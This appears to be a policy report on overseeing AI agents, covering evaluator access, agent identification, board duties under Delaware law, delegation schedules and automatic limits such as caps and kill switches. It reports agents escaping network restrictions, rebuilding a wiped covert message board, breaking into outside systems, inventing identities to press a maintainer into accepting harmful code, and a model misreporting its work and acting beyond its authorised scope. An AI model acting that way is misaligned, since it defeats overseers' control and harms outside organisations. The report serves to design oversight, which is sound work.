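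Employees may know what a log doesn't contain, such as who received a warning and what they did about it, but they may risk their jobs by sharing it. After the companies had promised to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators who depend on their candour will learn less.

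An auditor can compare all these accounts if the company lets her see enough. METR proposes investigating incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR has examined the Hugging Face attack and is now investigating Anthropic's incidents. However, these investigations began after the harm, so outside investigators have to rely on what people saved at the time.

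### What access the embedded evaluators have received

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can follow training and deployment as they happen.

Anthropic published the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what Anthropic removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages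 its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. If customer data includes transcripts of customers' agents, METR can study agents the company uses internally but can't read the log of an agent like the one in Rotterdam. The legal exclusion may also hide what the company's lawyers advised about when to notify a victim.

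Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than METR. It is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

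Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work, which is still at an early stage. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture does not meet. Accenture might still do careful work, but a bad report about Anthropic could cost it money elsewhere.

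OpenAI was further behind. In October it said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would give details in the coming weeks. According to CNA, Reuters had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more open.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with rotating staff. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

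Krell is right that six people can't look for individual incidents in hundreds of millions of transcripts. But they could test the monitors with planted cases, or follow ten alarms from the first flag to the board's papers. If three of those alarms got no further than a manager, the board would learn something its own managers might not have told it. However, METR can only publish its findings, whereas bank examiners report to a regulator with legal powers.

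### Tying an agent to a person or company

Wikimedia believed the agents were OpenAI's but could not confirm it. A host authority that is equally unsure doesn't know which company to call, whose logs to request or which foreign regulator could help.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses "thin" identification to mean tying every action by an AI to some human principal. The paper imagines a household whose AI agents improve its internet connection by using nearby networks, including one that belongs to a defence contractor. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody claims the one that approved the change. The paper compares thin identification with the "know your customer" rules that tie financial transactions to identifiable people. It also argues for "thick" identification, so that the law could hold the agents themselves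 to account, but a host authority looking for someone to call needs only the thin kind.

One way is to use digital certificates. A registrar verifies a company's identity and gives it a certificate linked to a secret key. The company's agent signs each request with the key, and the website can confirm the signature without learning the key. If something goes wrong, the host authority can get the company's name by giving the certificate number to the registrar.

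Agents that start other agents are harder to oversee. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) warns that agents pass instructions and credentials along chains whose links are rarely verified, so accountability could be lost at each handover. Each new agent would need a certificate that leads back through the chain to the freight firm and the developer. Without the full chain, a Dutch investigator might find the software house that sold the booking tool but not the company that can switch off the model.

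Identification also reduces privacy. Someone whose agent reads about an illness or contacts a journalist may not want a permanent number attached to each visit. Websites could combine their records to follow that person across the internet, and a government could use the registrar to find its critics. The registrar could issue a different number for each website and reveal the name only under a legal order. This would protect people better, but a host authority might have to wait for a foreign court, and the information lag would grow again.

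Evasion is the harder problem. An agent that has broken into a system doesn't need to sign its requests, and a person running downloaded weights can leave out the certificate. An agent that steals another company's key would send investigators to the wrong company. Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption won't be enough, but a legal duty wouldn't reach everyone either.

Websites could refuse agents without certificates. This is practical for a port's booking system, where every user already logs in, although the flaw that let the freight agent move other firms' bookings might also let it avoid the check. It is much harder for a public statistics portal, which has to serve anonymous people and can't easily tell an agent using an ordinary browser from a human researcher. For such sites, the developer could route all its test agents' traffic through internet addresses it has publicly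 listed as its own. The portal's owner could then recognise an agent without relying on it to identify itself, unless the agent had found another way onto the internet.

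## What may a board delegate, and what must it keep?

Identifying an agent and reading its logs achieve little unless someone at the developer has the authority to stop it. Delaware law mostly determines how far the boards of the best-known American developers may delegate that authority. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, have their headquarters in California but are registered in Delaware, and American courts generally judge directors by the law of the state where the company is registered.

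### What directors may hand over

Under Delaware's corporation statute, a company is run "by or under the direction of" its board. The words "under the direction of" let directors leave nearly all daily work to officers and staff. The full board must make a few decisions itself, such as recommending a merger to shareholders. But it can let an engineer halt an AI agent, or let the agent itself spend money.

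Software can't replace the directors, because every director must be a natural person. It is less clear how far directors may rely on software. The statute protects those who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. A monitoring program is not an officer, an employee or an expert, though its log may count as a record. A cautious board would have a named officer check the program's summary and present it as her own report.

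Delegating work to an AI agent doesn't remove the company's liability. *Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a guide from an Australian law firm, says that under Australian law organisations will generally be liable for what their AI systems do, even without explicit human instruction.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Directors who delegate must still try to find out how the work is going. The leading case, from 1996, concerned Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused its staff of paying doctors for referrals. Delaware's Court of Chancery said that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings such problems to the board. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) the state's Supreme Court confirmed that directors can breach this duty by failing to set up any reporting system at all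 or by consciously ignoring the one they have.

Delaware companies may exempt their directors from paying damages for careless decisions, and most do. But companies can't exempt directors from damages for bad faith, which breaches the duty of loyalty, as Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) explains. The law firm also warns that piecemeal oversight lower down in the company won't satisfy this duty, and that there is no settled standard yet for how much directors must oversee AI.

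*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding for risks central to a business. Blue Bell made only ice cream, and in 2015 three people died after eating products contaminated with listeria. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and its minutes showed no sign that the warnings had reached it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the shareholders' claim go ahead. The directors needed some way of hearing about listeria, even if they had no expertise in microbiology. For a company whose main product is AI agents, preventing break-ins by those agents is probably as central as food safety is to an ice cream maker.

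In 2023 the Court of Chancery held that officers owe the duty of oversight too, in a case where shareholders accused McDonald's former head of human resources of ignoring signs of sexual harassment. An officer's duty usually covers her own area and includes passing serious warnings upward. This could matter a great deal at an AI developer, where the head of security is likely to see a warning long before any director does.

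Most of these claims fail. The judge in Caremark called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Even the famous successes ended in settlements, of $60 million at Blue Bell and $237.5 million at Boeing. Boeing's board had no committee for aircraft safety when two crashes killed 346 people. Giunta and Suvanto point out in *Board Oversight of AI* that a Delaware court has recognised cybersecurity as "mission critical" for online software companies. That case involved SolarWinds, whose software Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. The court still dismissed the claim, although the shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years.

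A claim over the Hugging Face attack would face the same difficulty. OpenAI had a safety committee, a written framework and monitors on many of its agents, so it would be hard to argue that it had no system at all. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that one team's observations from late May weren't apparent to the leaders who handled an early security incident on 5 July. If those leaders didn't know, the directors probably didn't either, and they can't have consciously ignored a warning they never received. The directors have had plenty of warnings since, so they would be in a weaker position after a similar attack next year.

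Directors also owe this duty to their company, not to outsiders its AI might harm, so shareholders can sue on the company's behalf but the port operator in Rotterdam can't. Any damages go to the company. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, but that doesn't give outsiders a right to sue. Even shareholders may have no losses worth suing to recover. Blue Bell and Boeing lost enormous sums, whereas breaking into a statistics portal may cost a developer very little.

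### Britain's senior managers regime

British financial regulation instead holds named individuals responsible. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016, requires a firm to state in writing what each senior manager is responsible for. Regulators must approve managers before they take up the role. When the firm breaks a rule, regulators can punish the manager responsible for that area if he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

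In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and up to 1.9 million people had trouble reaching their money. Five years later, a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for relying on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough. An executive who accepts a developer's assurance that its agents are safe could make the same mistake.

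The regulator had to prove that the manager fell short, but unlike a Delaware shareholder, it didn't have to show bad faith. It could also act without waiting for shareholders. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

The regime covers a British bank that uses an AI agent but not the developer that trained it. If a similar rule covered developers, Services Australia could have asked for the executive responsible for test agents with internet access, who could not have said it was somebody else's job. But naming an executive helps only if she can stop the agents herself, because a head of safety who needed the product team's permission would mainly be someone to blame.

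### Who governs OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Since a restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, has controlled the company that builds OpenAI's models. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety at the company. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Google DeepMind is part of Google and has no comparable outside body.

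| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors | The Foundation | Shareholders and the trust, which can choose a majority | Alphabet's shareholders; its two founders hold about half of the votes |
| Who can halt a model | Management or the board; the safety committee can halt a release | Management or the board; the trust can only change the directors | Google's management or Alphabet's board |
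| Who must be told | The committee's chair may attend company board meetings and see their safety information | Under the safety policy in force in 2025, the board and trust, before certain releases | Internal councils, which review plans for dangerous capabilities under the 2025 safety framework |

The rules on who must be told focus on new models and their abilities, so a board could receive every required report and still not learn that an existing agent had recently broken into a foreign website.

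OpenAI's committee has become more independent. When the board created it in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who therefore helped to oversee his own decisions (OpenAI, 2024). That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. UNB, relaying an Associated Press interview with Kolter, reports that it has four members.

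The committee's best-known power applies only to releases. OpenAI (2025) describes it as the authority to delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns. When the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed to the restructuring, their conditions confirmed that the committee could require safety measures, up to halting a release. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a committee that only reviewed releases would not have come across it.

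Most decisions are made below the committee. Under OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and the committee oversees those decisions. The committee therefore depends heavily on the staff who prepare the assessments.

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI told the technology site TNW that it had not disbanded the team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) says both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams handle separate risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI adds that these staff all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

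So the dispute is partly about what counts as a team. TNW sees a case for the change, because a central team's warnings can go unread, while specialists who work beside the engineers may catch problems sooner. But those specialists may find it harder to object to a product their colleagues want to launch. If nobody below Jain sees all the risks together, Kolter's committee will depend even more on what she tells it.

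Anthropic's trust can eventually replace directors who handle an incident badly, but it can't stop an AI agent. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Alphabet's board oversees a far larger business and must divide its attention between Google DeepMind's agents, advertising and antitrust cases. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance as part of settling a shareholder suit over antitrust, which suggests that even suits with little chance of reaching a final judgment can change a board.

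### Two early failures of information

Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board in November 2023, said in May 2024 that the directors had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024) repeated her account and asked how open Sam Altman would be with the new committee. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dispute, replied in *The Economist* that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for eight months.

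That reply explains why managers might not have thought the launch worth reporting to the board. They misjudged its importance, as almost everyone else did. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake in 2026 when they treated the Medicare breach as a technical matter. A rule that managers must report "important" events fails when they misjudge what is important. It is safer to name events that anyone can recognise, such as opening a product to the public or entering someone else's computer system without permission.

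The other case involved Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor at the time. The two companies had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of its search engine Bing in India without that approval, apparently using an unreleased version of GPT-4. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that small tests had included results from an early version and that the joint board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

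In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey reports that an OpenAI director heard about the tests from an employee just after a long board meeting at which nobody had mentioned them. The companies had a rule and a body to apply it, but the approval requirement, like Knight Capital's limit, couldn't block anything, so Microsoft could start a test without the body's consent.

### Who decided on the pauses of 2026

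OpenAI paused work on its models several times between July and September 2026. The table lists what OpenAI and the press have said about each decision.

| Date | Decision | Who announced or explained it | Recorded role of the board or its safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Stricter controls on research systems after the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | The committee oversaw the review and received regular briefings |
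| 7 August | Pause of work on the Astra model that did not meet new security rules | OpenAI | None |
| 18 August | Two-week pause, already taken, in some training; largest planned run still on hold | OpenAI; Altman; chief scientist Jakub Pachocki | None |
| 28 August | Restart of a large run | OpenAI, on 1 September | None |
| 25 September | Pause in training the latest models | OpenAI | None |
| 28 September | Delay of the GPT-6.1 Astra model | Saachi Jain | None |

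The July entry comes from OpenAI (2026), in which the company also promised to take its completed review to the committee. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the decision of 7 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the two-week pause, which covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models meant for release. That statement uses "we" throughout and doesn't name a decision-maker, and neither does OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which reported the restart.

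Altman explained his reasons to *TIME*, saying that the company's most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. That makes him the person most likely to have made or at least approved the decision. This would also fit the framework, which gives such decisions to the company's leadership. But TNW noted in August that OpenAI had not said who decided, and the company's later statements don't settle the question.

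There is no more detail for September. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, an Associated Press story, quotes only a company statement that training would resume once OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", and Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes the delay to concerns among the company's researchers. The delay was a release decision, where the committee's power is clearest, but an executive announced it.

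The committee may well have taken part, since boards seldom publish what their committees discuss, but the public record shows only that it received briefings, not that it made any decision of its own. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which opposed OpenAI's restructuring, calls the July incident the most significant test yet of the committee's supposed power over the company. The public evidence suggests that this power was not tested, because management chose to pause. It would matter most if managers wanted to go ahead and the committee disagreed, and no such case is publicly known.

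It is also unclear how much choice OpenAI had about pausing. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework committed the company to pausing development once a model reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, as Astra might have done. Fortune (2026) reports that outside experts had argued in July that the models behind the Hugging Face attack might already have crossed the line that required a pause. OpenAI itself judged whether its models had reached that level. A board that commits to a pause in advance should therefore also decide who makes that judgement, and hear the evidence if outsiders disagree.

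### A delegation schedule for the freight agent

Evans and colleagues suggest giving each AI agent a role description and an authority matrix, as companies do for staff, along with "bright lines" that no agent may cross. The schedule below does this for the invented freight programme, using illustrative amounts.

| Decision | Who may take it |
|---|---|
| Change the client's own bookings, up to 100 a night; pay up to $200 extra per container | The agent |
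| Allow up to 300 changes for one night; pay up to $2,000 extra per container | Duty engineer |
| Connect the agent to a new port; raise its standing limits; restart it after a minor unauthorised action | Executive responsible for the programme |
| Let agents create other agents; run them without monitoring; restart them after serious harm to an outsider; change this schedule | Board or its safety committee |
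| Change other firms' bookings without permission; use a security flaw or somebody else's login; alter the logs | Nobody |

An engineer or executive can still refuse something the schedule allows. The agent's powers should lapse when its job changes. Evans and colleagues recommend a new assessment whenever an agent's autonomy, access or surroundings change materially, so the board's approval of an agent for Rotterdam wouldn't automatically cover Singapore.

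Halting needs different rules from approving, because a wrong halt usually costs money, while wrongly delaying a halt can hurt someone. In the earlier figures, halting the whole service overnight would lose $50,000 in service, and a rogue agent that continued would do $200,000 of damage to the port. If halting would prevent all of that damage, it is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds one in four. Stopping only one customer's agent might cost $500, which is worthwhile when that chance exceeds one in 400.

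In the monitoring example above, about one raw alarm in 1,050 was real, compared with about one in 13 after a second program had checked them. On these figures, a checked alarm justifies stopping one agent immediately but not the whole service, and a raw alarm justifies neither. The schedule has to require staff to include the port's losses in these calculations.

At 3 a.m., the duty engineer may stop any single agent without asking anyone. To halt the whole service, she must first call the executive on duty, but if nobody answers within ten minutes, she may halt it herself. The company can't punish her for a halt made in good faith. When it is 3 a.m. in California, it is noon in Rotterdam, so the port needs a phone number that someone will answer at that hour. Evans and colleagues add that people without specialist technical knowledge should be able to stop an agent, and that companies should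 test this regularly.

OpenAI's new procedure is similar in places. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the freight agent began changing other firms' bookings at 2 a.m. and the monitor flagged it at once, this procedure would stop it by about 3 a.m., after roughly 50 changes instead of 400. The Medicare agent finished in about an hour, so the same procedure might have stopped it only as it was finishing.

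Restarting an AI system calls for more caution than stopping it. On 5 July, OpenAI's security team began dealing with a problem caused by the company's test agents, and later rebuilt the affected server. The rebuild wiped the agents' unauthorised message board, though the leaders handling the problem didn't know what the message board was. Hacking tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had rebuilt the message board. Three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems. Whoever approves a restart therefore needs every earlier report about the same agents. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

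The last part of the schedule covers reports.

| Event | Who must hear | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm the duty engineer can't clear | Responsible executive | 1 hour |
| A monitor that fails, or that an agent has weakened | Responsible executive | 1 hour |
| Confirmed entry into an outsider's system without permission | Chief executive, chair of the safety committee and the affected organisation | 24 hours |
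| An agent that was refused access and tried another way in | Head of safety | Next working day |
| Halts, restarts, raised limits and results of drills | Safety committee | Monthly |

The chair and the port operator hear at the same time. The 24 hours start only when an alarm is confirmed, which leaves a loophole because confirmation can be delayed. The schedule closes most of it by requiring that an executive be told about unresolved alarms within an hour, and by treating any alarm still unresolved after three days as confirmed.

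### Whether directors have the time and expertise

The obvious objection is that directors can't do this job. They work part-time, and Giunta and Suvanto say that boards generally lack education about AI. A safety committee that meets six times a year for three hours has 18 hours a year, enough to examine 108 alarms at ten minutes each. That is about a tenth of what the better monitor in the earlier example sends to reviewers in a month. Directors who try to keep up may also start managing the company themselves, which Giunta and Suvanto warn against with the phrase "Noses In, Fingers Out".

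The usual reply is that directors should set limits and check that they work, and leave the alarms to staff. This answers the point about time quite well. A committee could approve the freight schedule in one meeting. Twice a year, it could have an outsider plant a harmful-looking run and measure how long the duty engineer takes to stop it. If the target is one hour and the engineer takes nine, directors can see the problem without technical training. Such a test would probably have exposed Knight Capital's disconnected limit before the company lost any money.

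The reply is weaker on expertise, because somebody has to know which limits to set. A director who has never heard of agents leaving each other messages won't think to forbid it. Boards can recruit people who understand the technology, as OpenAI did with Kolter, or pay for independent advice. An outside auditor, which the White House accord of September 2026 calls for, could also help. But even experts will miss things, and some decisions can't be reduced to a limit. For example, whether to restart a very large training run after a serious incident depends on disputed evidence about how the next model will behave.

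For decisions like that, directors can at least insist on hearing from people who disagree. In July, OpenAI's committee could have asked each team, including the one that had noticed the message board, to tell it directly about the most worrying thing they had seen since spring.

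## Which limits work without waiting for a human decision?

A delegation schedule like the freight agent's has to work at 3 a.m., when the people who wrote it are asleep. The developer can train the model to respect the schedule, and the freight firm can add "change only our own bookings" to the night's instructions, but the agent could still change other bookings. An automatic limit is a restriction that software enforces without waiting for a human decision, such as a permission, a spending cap or an automatic halt. It doesn't depend on how the agent interprets its instructions or whether it follows them. If the agent's login opens only the freight firm's bookings, the port's server will refuse access to the rest, although a flaw in the server can still let the agent through, as in the freight case.

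OpenAI sees a model's underlying alignment as the "main lever" for avoiding this kind of harm and monitoring of the model's reasoning as an additional layer, according to Transformer, a publication about AI policy. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. Two episodes from the summer and autumn of 2026 show how far an overseer can rely on a model's alignment.

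### The British test runs of July 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July with seven models. Each agent had to solve a puzzle inside a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

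The conditions were unusual. AISI had left the internet open so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the puzzle without going outside the task. But some agents went outside it even with the right instructions. AISI isn't sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

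Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are rough because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. OpenAI says that its model's set-up did not work and that AISI removed it when the evaluation ended.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or specifically forbidden it. AISI says a specific prohibition had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. One might have prevented some of the 19 actions, but agents can also reason their way past a rule. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software package and found a way to copy the original. It considered whether this was allowed, decided it was fine and went ahead.

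### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal story, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it had trouble with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization." It would proceed without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

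Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off with "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when a booking system returns an error, but the same persistence can lead it to try to bypass a restriction that someone set deliberately.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. TNW gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's hacking filters off. Both findings could be right, since a model may behave better on most tasks and worse on difficult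 hacking tasks. A board therefore still needs limits that hold when the model misbehaves, even if the developer reports that it is better aligned than the last one.

### Narrow permissions and closed networks

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to give agents only the permissions they need for approved tasks. A freight agent might be able to read sailing times and edit its client's bookings but not delete an account or create a new login. Narrow permissions prevent a mistake in one task from spreading to others. They also take up staff time, because each new port or shipping line needs a new permission. An engineer tired of granting them one at a time may grant a very broad one.

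Network restrictions control which computers an agent can reach. If the freight agent can connect only to the port and two shipping lines, it can't reach a government health website. It also can't check a weather forecast unless someone has allowed that connection too. AISI says it already had detailed network controls in its other evaluations, and that its staff will now have to justify internet access each time.

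Every exception weakens a network restriction. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had blocked the internet for many of its training agents but let them install software through an internal server. The server could reach the internet, and the agents used it to get online. OpenAI then reduced the connections but kept some for purposes such as logging. Other AI agents that it assigned to test these defenses found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. On 20 September a research agent that OpenAI meant to keep offline reached a public chatbot.

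OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access. It says it searched for routes out and found none that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). This does not rule out harder routes. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

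OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards has brought "great cost and delays" to its research. A complete block is also little use outside the laboratory, because a freight agent with no connection to the port couldn't book containers.

### Caps, and a weekend with and without one

Permissions and network restrictions determine what an agent can do, while caps determine how much it can do. A payment card with a $2,000 daily limit, preferably enforced by the bank, restricts how much money an agent can lose. It doesn't prevent harm that involves no spending, such as moving another firm's booking. To limit that kind of harm, the developer can cap the number of external actions, meaning actions that change something in somebody else's system.

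Suppose the freight agent starts changing other firms' bookings at 6 p.m. on a Friday, at a rate of 100 an hour, day and night. One version has no cap. Another can take 200 external actions per calendar day and has used none yet that Friday. A third also gets 200, but then stops until a person renews its allowance. The table shows how many bookings each version changes before staff notice and stop it.

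| Time until the halt | No cap | 200 a day | 200 until renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 hours (2 a.m. Saturday) | 800 | 400 | 200 |
| 64 hours (10 a.m. Monday) | 6,400 | 800 | 200 |

The cap makes no difference to a problem that staff stop within two hours. Over the weekend it prevents 5,600 of the 6,400 changes. The capped agent changes 400 bookings by 2 a.m. on Saturday because its allowance resets at midnight. If the cap covered any 24-hour period, the capped agent's figures would be 100, 200 and 600.

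A cap can also shorten the detection delay. If the agent normally makes 60 changes a day, reaching 200 by 8 p.m. is a good reason to wake someone up. The drawback is that on a busy day, a client with 350 legitimate changes has to wait for 150 of them unless the duty engineer raises the limit. The developer also needs a cap on the total across all copies of the agent, because a thousand copies limited to 200 changes each could still make 200,000 a day.

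### Authority that expires

Most permissions let an agent carry on if nobody does anything, but expiring authority stops it unless someone renews the permission, as in the last column of the table. For example, the agent's access key might stop working at 6 a.m. every day unless the duty engineer issues a new one. This suits a distant overseer because it works even if the overseer is asleep or hasn't heard about the problem.

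The drawback is that agents will sometimes stop for no good reason, for instance because the engineer is ill. Renewal can also become a habit, and an engineer who renews forty keys every morning is unlikely to look closely at any of them. Each key should therefore come with a short record of what the agent did the day before. The powers that could do the most harm should expire soonest.

### Halts by software and by duty staff

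An automatic halt stops an agent when software detects a particular signal. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, within the company's 30-minute target, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Mint. An agent taking 100 harmful actions an hour would have taken 25 before the alert and about 250 more before the run stopped. An automatic halt at the alert would have prevented those 250.

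Automatic stops risk false alarms, but some signals need little judgement, such as an agent connecting to the internet when it has no reason to use it, or somebody switching off the monitor. A developer can reasonably stop a single agent automatically for either of these and leave ambiguous cases to people.

Those people need authority to act without asking headquarters. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team began looking at the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had terminated every run and isolated the relevant machines. Responding that quickly left no time to consult a committee. But the agents had begun misbehaving on 25 July, so the halt still came three days late. AISI had detected the misbehaviour through general monitoring, not a system designed to watch the evaluation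 as it ran.

Under the freight schedule, the duty engineer in California can already stop any single agent. A developer with customers on several continents could also let a duty officer in each region stop any single agent working there. In the earlier example, the halt came two hours after the port's discovery at eight. If a duty officer in Rotterdam had halted the agent by 8.15, it would have changed about 310 bookings instead of 400.

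Such officers will sometimes stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong, and the company has to accept this in advance. They also need a control that the agent can't reach, regular practice in using it, and a written procedure, which Knight Capital's staff didn't have.

### What regulators require of automated trading

Trading software sends orders faster than anyone could approve them, so financial regulators require automatic limits. The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. Until then, some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders straight to exchanges in the broker's name without checking them first.

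The rule requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also catch orders that appear to be duplicates or have the wrong price or size. They must work before an order reaches the exchange. With narrow exceptions, they must also be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't switch them off.

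The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, also requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". The firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must have direct access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does. Alerts about unexpected trading must appear within five seconds.

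The regulation also requires a system to switch itself off after its algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times. It must stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The freight agent's limit of 200 actions before renewal works in a similar way.

### Did the trading limits reduce harm?

In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the firm in 2024, found that its automatic controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm that sold shares in portions. It had sold $1.4 billion, about 0.3% of the original order, before the trader cancelled the rest. Citigroup had no hard block that would have rejected the whole order, and the trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading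 all the alerts in it.

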